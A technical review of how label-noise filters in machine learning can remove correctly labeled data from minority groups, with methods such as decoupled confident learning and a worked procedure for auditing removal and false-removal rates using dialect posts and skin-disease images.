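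The way researchers test a filter can also change which group it appears to favor. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) concludes that programs for scoring the attractiveness of images respond to image fidelity rather than to demographic groups. It warns that simple tests with synthetic images can misjudge the size and direction of a bias, and recommends changing one attribute at a time in real images.

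### Why the results point in different directions

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies count different things. The finding that cleanlab flags privileged groups more often is based on all flags, right or wrong. Liu and colleagues and Modi and colleagues knew, or could reasonably assume, which examples were correct, and both found that minorities usually lost a larger share of their correct examples. A filter could have this effect and still flag privileged groups more often overall.

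The studies also define groups differently. Guha and colleagues chose groups by social advantage, while Liu and colleagues chose them by size. A disadvantaged group is not always small. Women, for example, may make up half of a dataset, which gives a filter plenty of examples to learn what is typical for them.

The result also depends on whether the filter can detect the group. Liu and colleagues tested filters that had language and race among their inputs, and color was easy to see in ColoredMNIST. Guha and colleagues, by contrast, hid age and sex from the classifiers they trained on one of the credit datasets. Hiding an attribute should make members of a small group harder to distinguish, though other information can still reveal the attribute.

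A group's overall removal rate can hide differences within classes. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women in a dataset earn more than $50,000, and all the labels are correct. A filter removes a third of the high-earning men, half of the high-earning women and nobody else. It removes 10% of all men but only 5% of all women, so men seem to fare worse. Yet the filter has removed half of the examples of high-earning women that a model could have learned from. Comparing the groups' removal rates within each class would reveal this.

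Finally, the groups may differ in how many of their labels or captions are wrong. A filter should remove more data from a group with more errors, so unequal removal can be a sign that it works. A filter that removes data equally from each group may be missing errors in the group that has more of them.

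## Labels that are wrong more often for one group

A filter that never deleted examples from a minority group would avoid removing too much of the group's data, but it would also keep every wrong label, and labels are wrong more often in some minority groups than in the majority. Researchers often call this group-dependent noise *label bias*. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) gives the example of crowd workers who were especially likely to label tweets in African American English as toxic, although speakers of the dialect understood the same tweets as harmless. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi) cites research in which doctors missed heart disease more often in women than in men. A model trained on such labels can learn to repeat the mistakes.

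### A consistent bias looks correct

Suppose a dataset contains 100 harmless posts in a dialect, and annotators label 60 of them toxic. If nothing in the text distinguishes those 60 from the other 40, an ideal classifier gives all 100 posts a probability of 0.6 for "toxic". The wrong labels have a loss of 0.51 and the correct ones a loss of 0.92. A filter that flags every label that differs from the classifier's prediction flags the 40 correct labels and none of the errors. If it deletes those posts, the 60 harmless dialect posts that remain are all labeled toxic. If it relabels them as toxic, the number of wrong labels rises from 60 to 100.

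If the bias were milder and annotators had wrongly labeled only 30 of the posts toxic, the same filter would flag those 30 errors and nothing else. A user who saw only the filter's output could not tell the two cases apart, because the filter flags the less common label in both.

### When raters disagree

Calling those 60 labels wrong assumes there is a right answer, but people from different groups may disagree about what is offensive. Li and colleagues note that one person may find a post hateful and another harmless. A majority vote does not solve this if most of the raters share the same stereotypes.

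A post's label can depend on which raters the project recruited. Suppose ten people rate a post, eight who don't speak the dialect and two who do. Six of the eight non-speakers call it toxic and both speakers call it harmless, so the label is "toxic" by 6 votes to 4. If the two groups had been equal in size and had answered in the same proportions, only 37.5% of the raters would have called the post toxic, and its label would have been "harmless".

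Whether "toxic" is an error here depends on the purpose of the label. If the label should record whether a post would hurt the people it addresses, speakers of the dialect are probably the better judges. If it should predict which posts a website's users will report, a vote among a broader group may be more accurate. Until a project chooses a purpose, it can't determine which of these posts are mislabeled or calculate a false removal rate for them. Keeping every rater's answer instead of a single label would at least preserve the disagreement, which a filter might otherwise treat as noise.

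### Equal results on wrong labels

Comparing a model's error rates between groups to check for bias can be misleading if the labels are themselves biased, as Wang, Liu and Levy (2021) show in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*. The table presents one of their examples as loan applications. All the labels in group A are correct, and a quarter of those in group B are wrong. The model's recall, the share it approves of the people who would repay, has to be equal in both groups according to the recorded labels.

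| Type of applicant | Group A | Group B, true labels | Group B, recorded labels | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 would not repay | 300 would not repay | 75 repay, 225 do not | Reject |
| 2 | 100 would not repay | 100 would repay | 75 repay, 25 do not | Approve |
| 3 | 100 would repay | 100 would repay | 75 repay, 25 do not | Reject |
| 4 | 100 would repay | 100 would repay | 75 repay, 25 do not | Approve |

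The model approves 100 of the 200 people in group A who would repay, and 150 of the 300 people in group B labeled as repaying. Recall therefore appears to be 50% in both groups. But the model approves 200 of the 300 people in group B who would actually repay, so the true recall there is 67%.

Requiring equal recall also does harm in this example. Without that requirement, the model that best fits the recorded labels would reject type 2 and approve type 3, and true recall would be 100% in group A and 67% in group B. The requirement makes recall look equal, but it lowers true recall to 50% in group A and leaves it at 67% in group B.

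Wang and colleagues also derive a formula for the hidden gap. It applies when both recall and the false positive rate (the share of negatives that the model approves) are equal across groups on the recorded labels:

gap in true recall = |R − F| × |e_A − e_B|

R is the recall and F is the false positive rate, both measured on the recorded labels. e_A and e_B are the shares of true positives in each group whose recorded label is negative. Suppose R is 0.8, F is 0.2, and 5% of the true positives in group A and 40% in group B are recorded as negative. True recall is then 0.77 in group A and 0.56 in group B, a gap of 0.21. By this formula, the gap disappears only if e_A equals e_B or if the model's decisions are unrelated to the recorded labels.

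The formula relies on the strong condition that, among people with the same group and recorded label, the model's decisions are unrelated to the true label. If the model is right about some of the people whose labels are wrong, the condition fails, and the true gap may be larger or smaller than the formula gives. The loan example also breaks the condition, so a gap can be hidden even when the condition fails. In that case, equal labeling error rates across groups may not prevent a hidden gap, because random errors make a positive label less reliable in a group where a smaller share of people are truly positive.

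Wang and colleagues measured the harm from such constraints using Adult, a census dataset for predicting income. They changed 30% of women's labels at random and left men's labels alone. Requiring equal recall lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men.

A risk score is equally *calibrated* across groups if the same score means the same risk in each. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi prove that if label error rates differ between groups, a score that is equally calibrated on the recorded labels will generally not be equally calibrated on the true ones. They assume that errors depend only on a person's group and true label. Suppose 30% of the men and 30% of the women with a certain score have been diagnosed with heart disease. If doctors miss 10% of cases in men and 40% in women, and never diagnose the disease in someone who doesn't have it, the true rates are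 33% for men and 50% for women.

### A few errors in one group

A small number of errors can do a lot of harm if they are concentrated in one group. In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) tested 22 classifiers on 15 tabular datasets of 2,220 to about 4 million records. They compared random errors with errors in one subgroup, such as a racial minority or people in poverty. In the second case, the subgroup's labels had a noise rate of 30%, with most errors in one direction, but only about 7% of all labels were wrong.

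Several of the classifiers lost little accuracy when the errors were random. CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, averaged 85.1% accuracy without added errors and 83.6% when 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. Errors in one subgroup generally did more damage, though accuracy sometimes didn't show it. In a dataset for predicting unemployment, accuracy stayed near 97%, but the gap in recall between racial groups reached about 0.79 for logistic regression. Only 3.5% of the people in this dataset were unemployed, so a model's recall could differ greatly by race with little effect on its overall accuracy.

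The results varied between datasets. On data about hospital deaths, accuracy in ranking patients by risk fell sharply while the gaps between groups changed little. Models designed to be fair helped only when set to equalize results for the attribute that had the errors. Jackson and colleagues recommend checking a sample of labels from each sensitive subgroup. They added the label errors themselves and did not test noise filters, but their results are a good reason not to exempt a minority group from cleaning.

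### A separate filter for each group

Decoupled Confident Learning, the method that Li and colleagues propose, cleans each group separately. It adapts confident learning for tasks with two classes, positive and negative, in three steps:

1. Divide the data by group and train a separate classifier on each group. Use cross-validation to get p, the probability of a positive label, for every example.
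2. Calculate two cut-offs for each group. L is the average p among the group's examples labeled positive, and U is the average among those labeled negative.
3. Remove examples labeled negative if p is at least L, and examples labeled positive if p is at most U.

As with class-specific cut-offs, a lower L makes it easier to find positive examples mislabeled as negative in a group the model is less confident about.

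Li and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated cases, 70% of them from the majority group. Each case had two measurements. The two classes differed mainly in the first for the minority group and mainly in the second for the majority group, so a single simple classifier mostly learned the majority's pattern. The researchers mislabeled 40% of the minority's true positives as negative and 20% of the majority's true negatives as positive. They also mislabeled 5% of the minority's true negatives and 5% of the majority's true positives.

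Decoupled Confident Learning found more of the errors than ordinary confident learning, and a larger share of the labels it removed were wrong. For the minority group, ordinary confident learning was worse than deleting examples at random, because it removed many correctly labeled true positives. Suppose a minority group has 1,000 true positives, 400 of them labeled negative. If a filter deletes 300 of the 600 correctly labeled ones and none of the errors, the mislabeled share rises from 40% to 57%.

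The simulation suits the method because the groups need different classifiers and errors depend only on group and true class. Li and colleagues also tested the method on real hate speech labels, comparing posts about young adults with posts about seniors. The labels to be cleaned came from asking raters a single question, whether a post was hate speech. The reference labels came from a more careful scale that combined raters' answers on eight aspects of a post, such as whether it humiliated people or incited violence, after inconsistent raters were excluded.

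In this test, the method found more errors than ordinary confident learning, but about the same share of the labels it removed were wrong, so it must also have removed more correct labels. If half of the removed labels are wrong, catching 60 errors instead of 40 means deleting 60 correct labels instead of 40. The groups were defined by whom the posts targeted, not by who wrote them, so the test gives little evidence about bias against a dialect. A bias shared by most raters could also affect the reference labels.

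### Small groups and mostly wrong labels

Training a separate classifier for each group leaves small groups with little data. The minority in the simulation had enough, with about 3,000 cases and only two measurements per case. But if a skin dataset has 50 pictures of mycosis fungoides and five show dark skin, a separate classifier for dark skin has at most five examples of the disease, and fewer during cross-validation.

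A classifier trained on only one group also can't use correct labels from other groups. A shared model might learn from harmless posts in standard English that a certain joke is not toxic, and then classify the same joke in a dialect as harmless. If a classifier is trained only on the dialect posts, most of its examples of such jokes are labeled toxic. Separate models are better when the groups really need different rules, as in the simulation, but a shared model may be better when the groups differ mainly in how people label them.

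The method can sometimes correct a group's labels even if most of the labels in one class are wrong. In the table, a dialect group has 100 harmless posts and 50 toxic ones, and an ideal classifier can tell the two kinds apart. For each kind, the classifier's probability of a toxic label equals the share of those posts that annotators labeled toxic.

| Harmless posts labeled toxic | Toxic posts labeled harmless | U | L | Wrong labels removed | Correct labels removed |
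|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 5 of 50 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 65 of 65 | 0 of 85 |
| 60 of 100 | 30 of 50 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0 of 90 | 60 of 60 |

In the first row, harmless posts have a probability of 0.6 and toxic posts 0.9. The method removes all the errors, whereas a filter based on the most probable class would have deleted the correct labels of the harmless posts. But the harmless posts are only 0.03 below the cut-off, so a small error in the estimated probabilities could leave many wrong labels in place.

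In the second row, toxic posts have a probability of only 0.4. Annotators call harmless posts toxic more often than they call toxic posts toxic, so the method removes every correct label and keeps every error. This happens when the two error rates in a group add up to more than 1. Wang and colleagues assume the sum is less than 1, but nobody can confirm this from the recorded labels alone.

### Limiting each group's share

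Another approach is to train a single model but control how many examples the filter selects from each group. *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (Roh, Whang and colleagues, 2021) developed this approach for filters that use the small-loss rule. The researchers divided COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, into four sets by label and gender. The smallest set had the highest average loss throughout training, so a small-loss filter would discard a larger share of it than of the other sets.

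Their method selects examples in order of increasing loss, skipping any that would give one group too large a share of the selected examples with that label. If a group still falls short of its intended share, the method gives its selected examples more weight. For instance, if a group should supply 200 examples but supplies only 100, each counts twice. After each pass through the data, the method raises the share of whichever group has the higher loss.

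The researchers changed 10% of the COMPAS labels and tested each part of the method. The gap in the table is the largest difference between a group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate, among people with the same true label.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.3% | 0.123 |
| Small-loss filter | 53.6% | 0.145 |
| Filter with limits on shares | 53.1% | 0.152 |
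| Filter with extra weights | 52.0% | 0.110 |
| Filter with both | 52.1% | 0.044 |

The limits on shares did not reduce the gap by themselves, but combining them with the weights reduced it by more than two thirds. The small-loss filter widened the gap in this test but narrowed it in three other tests, which used simulated data and data with errors in one group.

All the accuracies in the table are close to chance. An older method by some of the same researchers reached 62.0% with a separate set of correctly labeled examples, but only 50.2% when that set had the same errors as the training data. Correct labels therefore improved accuracy much more than the selection method did. Roh and colleagues also assume that the user knows how many labels are wrong.

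As with DRoP's class quotas, raising the share of a group with high loss can backfire if many of its labels are wrong. The researchers partly tested this by concentrating the changed labels in one group. On COMPAS, their method still reduced the gap from 0.668 with ordinary training to 0.084. But only 10% of all labels were wrong, so the test does not cover a group in which most labels are wrong.

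### Later methods

In *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) try to keep more of the correctly labeled but low-confidence examples from small groups. They train one network on each group, as Decoupled Confident Learning does, but then use each network to check the whole dataset. They also lower the confidence cut-offs, partly by shrinking high probabilities before averaging them. A probability of 0.90 counts as about 0.83, while 0.30 stays almost the same.

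The researchers added label bias to four real datasets by changing negative labels to positive in the privileged group and positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged one. On Adult, with 20% of those labels changed, their method had a test error of 15.8% and a recall gap of 0.12, compared with 22.6% and 0.17 for ordinary confident learning. On COMPAS, when they changed 40% of positive labels in the disadvantaged group and left the other group's labels unchanged, their method had the lowest error but was less fair than a method that reweights examples, with a recall gap of 0.16 compared with 0.04. They did not compare their method with Decoupled Confident Learning. Because each network checks the other group's data, the method could also remove correctly labeled examples if the groups need different classifiers.

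The pretrained model CLIP can also help with biased labels. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses it to help choose training images with labels that the current network has not yet learned but that are plausible according to CLIP. Because CLIP may have its own biases, the method adds a correction that compares groups. The authors tested it on photographs of celebrities, with heavy makeup as the label and gender as the group. With 40% label bias, it reached 85.2% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for random selection and 61.6% for CLIP alone.

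It also reduced the difference between men and women in how often the model predicted heavy makeup, from 0.31 with random selection to 0.20. But women in these photographs probably wear heavy makeup more often, so an accurate model should still show some difference. The share of selected images with fair labels fell as the bias increased. The researchers tested only bias they had added themselves.

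Wang and colleagues keep all the data and use each group's estimated label error rates to adjust the training loss and the fairness requirement. On the Adult dataset with added label errors, this reduced the largest gap between groups in recall or false positive rate from 8.4 percentage points to between 1.4 and 1.7. On a credit dataset with only 1,000 records, one version of the method increased the gap from 2.7 points to 11.1. The researchers suspect the dataset's small size made the results unstable.

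All these methods require information about which group each example belongs to, which an organization may not have or may face legal limits on using. Most also depend, directly or indirectly, on each group's label error rate. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi acknowledge that these rates are in general impossible to estimate without further information or assumptions. For the dialect posts, raters who understand the dialect would have to relabel a sample.

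## Auditing which examples a filter removes

Relabeling a sample can also reveal whether a filter deletes one group's correct labels more often than another's. Suppose a company is training a classifier to recognize toxic posts. It has 95,000 labeled posts in standard English and 5,000 in a dialect, and its noise filter removes 4,750 (5%) of the standard English posts and 600 (12%) of the dialect posts. The company would log every filter decision, compare removal rates, and relabel random samples of removed and kept posts to estimate how often the filter removes correct labels and keeps wrong ones in each group. It would then test the filter on posts whose correct labels it already knows.

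### Logging every decision

For each post, the log should contain the recorded label, the group, the score, the cut-off and the action the filter took. Kept posts need entries too, because an auditor can use their scores to work out what a different cut-off would have removed. If the filter runs in several rounds, each round needs its own entries. The company also has to archive the deleted posts so that someone can relabel them later.

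Group information often disappears before filtering because a programmer leaves it out of the model's inputs. *mlinspect* (Grafberger, Guha and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that deals with this by following each row of data through a Python program. The tool compares the makeup of the data before and after each step and warns the user if a group's share changes by more than a chosen threshold. In one example, a table lists two 60-year-olds and two 20-year-olds. A filter that keeps a single postal code drops one of the 20-year-olds, so the share of 60-year-olds rises from half to two thirds, even though the filter doesn't use age.

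The company would need a strict threshold to get such a warning, because the dialect's share of the posts falls only from 5.0% to 4.65%. The warning also wouldn't indicate whether the removed labels were correct.

The log should also point to the evidence behind each label, such as a biopsy report. Guha and colleagues could not check the labels in their datasets, partly because publishers usually remove identifying details, so nobody can trace a row back to a person's bank or medical records. They also found that the testing software they had built on sometimes attached results to the wrong cleaning method. They fixed the bug and ran the whole study twice to confirm that the results matched.

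### Comparing removal rates

The company can now compare the two groups.

| Group | Posts | Removed | Removal rate | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 95,000 | 4,750 | 5% | 95% |
| Dialect | 5,000 | 600 | 12% | 88% |

A dialect post is 2.4 times as likely to be removed. The company should also compare removal rates across classes, and across groups within each class. Suppose 1,000 of the dialect posts are labeled toxic and 4,000 harmless, and the filter removes 60 of the toxic posts (6%) and 540 of the harmless ones (13.5%). It is then removing a larger share of the posts from which the classifier could learn that the dialect is harmless.

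Guha and colleagues use a G² test to check whether chance could explain a gap between two groups' removal rates. The test compares the actual counts with those expected if the rates were equal. With two groups, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. The value for the company's posts is about 352, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The test does not measure whether a gap is large enough to matter, though. If the largest dataset that Guha and colleagues studied were split into two equal groups, removal rates of 10.0% and 10.2% would differ significantly. In two classes of 20 examples each, removing two examples from one and five from the other would not be a significant difference.

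### Why the four-fifths ratio is too lenient

An auditor might judge the size of a gap by the four-fifths rule from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's hiring guidelines (EEOC, 2024). Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If "selected" means that the filter keeps a post, the ratio is 88/95, or 0.93, which is well above the 80% threshold.

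The ratio of the shares kept is a poor test for a filter that keeps most of its data. If the filter keeps 95% of the standard English posts, it could remove up to 24% of the dialect posts and still pass. If the auditor instead compares the removal rates, 5% and 12%, the ratio is 0.42 and the same filter fails. An audit should report both removal rates and the counts behind them, not only the ratio of the shares kept.

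Several filters can also each pass alone but fail when applied in sequence. If three filters each kept 95% of the standard English posts and 88% of the dialect posts that reached them, 86% and 68% would remain, a ratio of 0.795, just below four fifths. The EEOC guidelines start with the result of the whole hiring process and usually examine its parts only if the whole shows adverse impact. A data audit should check both the combined result and each filter, because fixing the problem requires knowing which filter caused it.

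Under the guidelines, 80% is not a strict limit. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are too small to be reliable. In that case, agencies may consider results from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. A company that filters new data every month could likewise combine several months of results for a small group if the filter has not changed.

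The rule's legal future is uncertain. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines, but notes that the agency's agenda states intent and does not change existing law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. In any case, the rule covers hiring and was not designed for cleaning data.

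### Unequal removal can be correct

Removal rates can't show bias by themselves, because a filter should remove more posts from a group with more wrong labels. If e is the share of a group's labels that are wrong, F is the false removal rate and C is the share of wrong labels that the filter catches, then

removal rate = F × (1 − e) + C × e

Suppose a filter removes 2% of correctly labeled posts and 80% of mislabeled posts in both groups. If 4% of the standard English labels and 13% of the dialect labels are wrong, it removes 5.1% of the first group and 12.1% of the second. These are almost exactly the company's removal rates, so the difference in label errors could explain the gap. The company has to relabel some posts to find out whether it does.

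### Relabeling removed and kept posts

The company draws separate random samples of removed and kept posts from each group. The samples have to be random because checking only the removed posts with the highest scores, which are likely to include the clearest errors, would make the filter look too accurate. Annotators should receive removed and kept posts mixed together, without the old labels, so that they can't guess what the filter decided.

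Suppose the annotators relabel 200 removed posts from each group. They find that the old label was correct for 60 of the standard English posts (30%) and 140 of the dialect posts (70%). Suppose also that 1% of the labels on kept posts are wrong in both groups. Let R be the number of posts removed, K the number kept, a the share of removed posts with correct labels, and b the share of kept posts with correct labels. Then

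false removal rate = R × a / (R × a + K × b)

| | Standard English | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels removed | 1,425 | 420 |
| Correct labels kept | 89,348 | 4,356 |
| False removal rate | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Wrong labels removed | 3,325 | 180 |
| Wrong labels kept (missed errors) | 903 | 44 |
| Share of wrong labels missed | 21% | 20% |

The filter is 5.6 times as likely to remove a correctly labeled dialect post as a correctly labeled standard English one, a much larger gap than the one in overall removal rates. About 4.5% of the labels are wrong in both groups, so label errors don't explain why the filter removes more dialect posts. An auditor who applies the four-fifths rule only to correctly labeled posts would still miss the problem, because the filter keeps 98.4% of the standard English posts and 91.2% of the dialect posts, and the resulting ratio of 0.93 is above the 0.8 threshold.

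If the filter removed correctly labeled dialect posts at the same rate as correctly labeled standard English ones, it would remove about 75 dialect posts instead of 420. Raising the cut-off for dialect posts might reduce the number of correct labels removed, but it would also keep some mislabeled posts. The company could estimate how many from the logged scores and the relabeled sample.

### How many posts to relabel

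For a share p estimated from n randomly chosen posts, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

When p is 70%, the margin is about 6 percentage points for a sample of 200 posts and 20 points for a sample of 20. The sample of 200 suggests that between 64% and 76% of the removed dialect labels were correct, which puts the false removal rate between about 8.1% and 9.5%. With only 20 posts, that range would be about 6.4% to 11.0%. For standard English, the false removal rate is between 1.2% and 1.9% based on 200 posts. These false removal ranges assume that the error rate among kept posts is exactly 1%.

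The formula slightly overstates the margin for the dialect, because 200 posts are a third of all the dialect posts removed. Multiplying the margin by √((R − n)/(R − 1)) reduces it from 6.4 points to 5.2. The correction is negligible for standard English, where 200 posts are only 4% of those removed.

A simple random sample of all the removed posts would contain too few from the dialect. Of 400 such posts, about 45 would be in the dialect, which gives a margin of 13 points. Taking 200 from each group reduces that margin, but the company then has to reweight the results to get a figure for the filter as a whole. Each sampled standard English post represents 4,750/200, or 23.75, removed posts, while each dialect post represents 3. The overall share of removed labels that were correct is

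(60 × 23.75 + 140 × 3) / 5,350 = 34.5%

Without the weights, the company would report 200 of 400, or 50%.

Missed errors are much harder to estimate because they are a small fraction of a large number of kept posts. If 1% of the kept labels are wrong, a sample of 200 contains two errors on average and none about 13% of the time. A sample with two errors is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%. Across that range, the filter could be missing between 3% and 47% of the errors in the dialect posts, while the false removal rate would hardly change. Estimating the 1% rate to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 kept posts from each group.

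The company can reduce this work by sampling more heavily from kept posts that score just below the cut-off, where it would expect more errors, and reweighting as before. It still needs to sample the other kept posts, because consistent errors, such as the memos labeled as letters in the document benchmark, can have low scores.

### Choosing annotators

The estimates depend on annotators who can recognize the rare class or understand the dialect. Suppose the company hires annotators who don't speak the dialect, and among the 200 removed dialect posts, they confirm only 60% of the 140 correct labels and wrongly confirm 10% of the 60 incorrect ones. They would report that 90 of the 200 labels (45%) were correct, when the true number is 140 (70%).

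If the annotators made mistakes at the same rates on kept posts as on removed ones, the estimated false removal rate would be 9.3%, close to the true 8.8%, because both parts of the formula would shrink together. But posts that confuse the filter may well confuse these annotators too. If the annotators confirm 98% of the correct labels on kept posts, which are easier, the estimate falls to 5.9%, about a third below the true rate.

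A company can measure its annotators' mistakes by including posts with well-established labels among the ones they review. If they confirm a share s of correct labels and a share f of wrong ones, then

true share correct = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

In this example, (0.45 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10) gives the correct 0.70. But dividing by 0.5 doubles the margin of error, from about 7 points to 14, even if s and f are known exactly. Hiring competent annotators is therefore better than correcting for poor ones. The test posts must also be as difficult as the removed ones, or the estimate of s will be too high.

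For dialect posts, competent annotators are people who speak the dialect, and the company has to define "toxic" for them. For mycosis fungoides, they are dermatologists with access to the biopsy report. Experts can still disagree, as the three dermatologists who reviewed skin images for CleanPatrick did, so at least two people should label each example independently.

Annotators won't be able to decide on some examples, and the audit should report these as undecided rather than force a choice. Suppose annotators find 120 of the 200 removed dialect labels correct and 40 wrong, and can't decide on the other 40. The share of removed labels that were correct is between 60% and 80%, and the false removal rate is between 7.6% and 9.9%, before allowing for sampling error.

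### Planting examples with known labels

An auditor can also plant known errors in the data and count how many the filter catches. The planted errors must not be marked as such for the filter, unlike the probe sets that help some filters classify examples. Planting errors is especially useful for estimating how many errors the filter misses, since 100 planted errors provide 100 direct tests, while a random sample of 200 kept posts might contain only two errors.

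Suppose the company takes 100 posts from each group that competent annotators have confirmed are harmless, and relabels them as toxic. If the filter catches 80 of the standard English errors and 60 of the dialect ones, the gap is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 12. If the planted errors are like the real ones, this would suggest that the share of dialect errors the filter misses is closer to 40% than to the 20% in the table.

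That condition is hard to meet. Liu and colleagues planted errors in several datasets to test Picket and other filters, and Picket usually ranked the corrupted records well. On a dataset of food records with real errors, all the filters did poorly, which the researchers attribute to its low number of errors. Planted errors can also be too isolated. A filter that accepts a consistent bias against a dialect could still catch a single planted error that contradicts many similar posts. To test for consistent bias, the company would have to relabel most of the posts that use a particular expression.

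The auditor should also add correctly labeled rare examples to the data and count how many the filter removes. Photos of biopsied skin lesions are well suited to this because their labels come from the biopsy, not from how the disease looks. The added examples should include early, easily confused cases, since a filter may keep typical cases and remove difficult ones.

Planting too many examples would change the result. Adding 20 correct pictures to a class of 50 makes the class easier to learn, so the filter might remove fewer of its pictures than usual. Adding 20 errors would make the class harder to learn, since almost 30% of it would then be wrong. The auditor can instead swap a few verified examples into the class, run the filter, and repeat with different ones. Twenty runs with two examples each give 40 tests, although they are not fully independent because the runs share most of their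 data.

### Many comparisons and very small groups

An audit that makes many comparisons will find some gaps by chance. Suppose a company compares removal rates for lighter and darker skin within each of the 114 conditions in Fitzpatrick17k. Even if the filter treats both groups alike, about six comparisons would show a significant difference at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each difference would need a p-value below 0.05/114, or about 0.0004, to count as significant. Guha and colleagues used this correction when comparing models, but they describe only an uncorrected 5% threshold for comparing how often each group was flagged.

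The Bonferroni correction can change a conclusion. Hong and colleagues audited the CLIP filter using two methods of estimating gender. With one method, 608 of 2,444 female faces passed the filter, compared with 847 of 3,070 male faces. This gap of 2.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.3, is significant at the 5% level in a single test, but would not be after a Bonferroni correction for three or more comparisons. The other method found a gap of 3.8 points among about 11,000 faces, which would be significant even at a much stricter level.

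The Bonferroni correction also makes real gaps harder to find, particularly in small groups. An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing a few main comparisons in advance. For the rest, the auditor can use the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps rather than the chance of any false alarm. This is reasonable if the auditor then relabels new samples to check those gaps.

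Audits still need to check combinations of groups, because comparing whole groups can hide opposite effects within them. Hong and colleagues found that female faces under about 20 passed the filter more often than male faces of the same age, but the pattern reversed at older ages. An audit of gender alone would have missed the lower pass rate for younger males. Guha and colleagues also studied combinations, but they compared only people with two advantages and people with two disadvantages, so their comparison by sex and race left out white women and Black men.

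Hong and colleagues did not report pass rates for combinations of identity words that appeared fewer than 10 times. This cutoff avoids some meaningless figures, but a pass rate of 30% measured on 10 examples still has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. Leaving out every small combination would also hide the groups that would be harmed most by losing data.

When a combination has very few examples, the auditor can check all of them instead of a sample. Suppose a dataset has five pictures of mycosis fungoides on dark skin, all confirmed by biopsy, and the filter removes three. The filter has removed exactly 60% of these correctly labeled pictures, with no margin of error. But a prediction of how often it would remove similar pictures in future would be very uncertain, because with only five pictures the rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

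Another option is to combine a small group's result with the rate for a larger one. If the filter removes 12% of pictures overall, the auditor could add 20 hypothetical pictures to the small group and assume they were removed at that rate. For a group that lost three of its five pictures, the estimate would then be (3 + 2.4)/(5 + 20), or 22%, instead of 60%. This prevents overreaction to a few chance removals, but it could also hide a serious problem in the small group, so the audit should also report the raw counts.

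Checking a large sample from every combination is rarely feasible. With 114 conditions, two skin groups and two possible filter decisions (keep or remove), Fitzpatrick17k would have 456 combinations. Relabeling 200 images for each would take 91,200 labels, but the dataset has only 16,577 images. A practical audit would compare removal rates across all conditions and skin groups, check every removed image in the smallest combinations, and use larger samples where the rates differ most or where mistakes would be most harmful.

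### Steps without a tested standard

Published work already covers parts of this audit. The mlinspect tool can track changes in group shares, and Hong and colleagues released the code they used to compare pass rates. Liu and colleagues could measure how many uncorrupted records remained in each group because they had added the errors themselves. Neither these studies nor the one by Guha and colleagues relabeled random samples of removed and kept examples from each group.

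These works therefore provide no tested standard for how many examples to relabel, how accurate the annotators must be, how closely planted errors should resemble real ones, or how large a gap in false removal rates is acceptable. The formulas for sampling error are well established, but they can't determine how much precision a particular decision requires. The company should set its own limit on the gap in false removal rates before seeing the results, so that it can't choose one that its filter happens to pass.

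*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes a standard of nine items that a fairness audit should disclose about its group data, because missing or unreliable group labels can change both the measured gaps and the remedy an audit recommends. The paper addresses audits that compare ways of making models fairer, but a filter audit has the same problem. If the company's software fails to recognize 1,000 of the 5,000 dialect posts, those posts will count as standard English, and any correct labels the filter removes from them will count toward the wrong group.

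## Auditing the trained model, and obtaining group data for it

A false removal rate measures what share of correct examples a filter removes, but not how much their loss raises the trained model's error. At a rate of 10%, the filter removes 3 correct examples from a class of 30 and 3,000 from a class of 30,000. Suppose a model's error rate on a class with n training examples is 2/√n. Losing 10% of the examples then raises the error rate from 36.5% to 38.5% in the small class, but only from 1.15% to 1.22% in the large one. Real learning curves differ, but extra examples usually help less as a class grows. Removing three pictures from the small class can also remove a whole kind of case, such as every picture of a disease on dark skin.

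### Training on four versions of the data

An auditor can measure the harm by training the same model on four versions of the dataset. For example, a dataset might have 600 pictures labeled eczema and 50 labeled mycosis fungoides, with a tenth of the labels in each class wrong. A filter removes 72 of the eczema labels, 27 of them correct, and 22 of the mycosis fungoides labels, 18 of them correct. The table's recall figures, which are invented, give the share of each disease's test pictures that the model recognizes.

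| Training data | Labeled eczema | Labeled mycosis fungoides | Wrong mycosis fungoides labels | Recall, eczema | Recall, mycosis fungoides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 600 | 50 | 5 | 90% | 50% |
| Filtered | 528 | 28 | 1 | 94% | 42% |
| Same number removed at random from each class | 528 | 28 | about 3 | 90% | 45% |
| Filtered, with correct examples restored | 555 | 46 | 1 | 93% | 56% |

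Filtering lowers recall for mycosis fungoides by 8 points, from 50% to 42%. In the restored version, which removes only the errors, recall rises to 56%. Removing the correct pictures as well lowers it to 42%.

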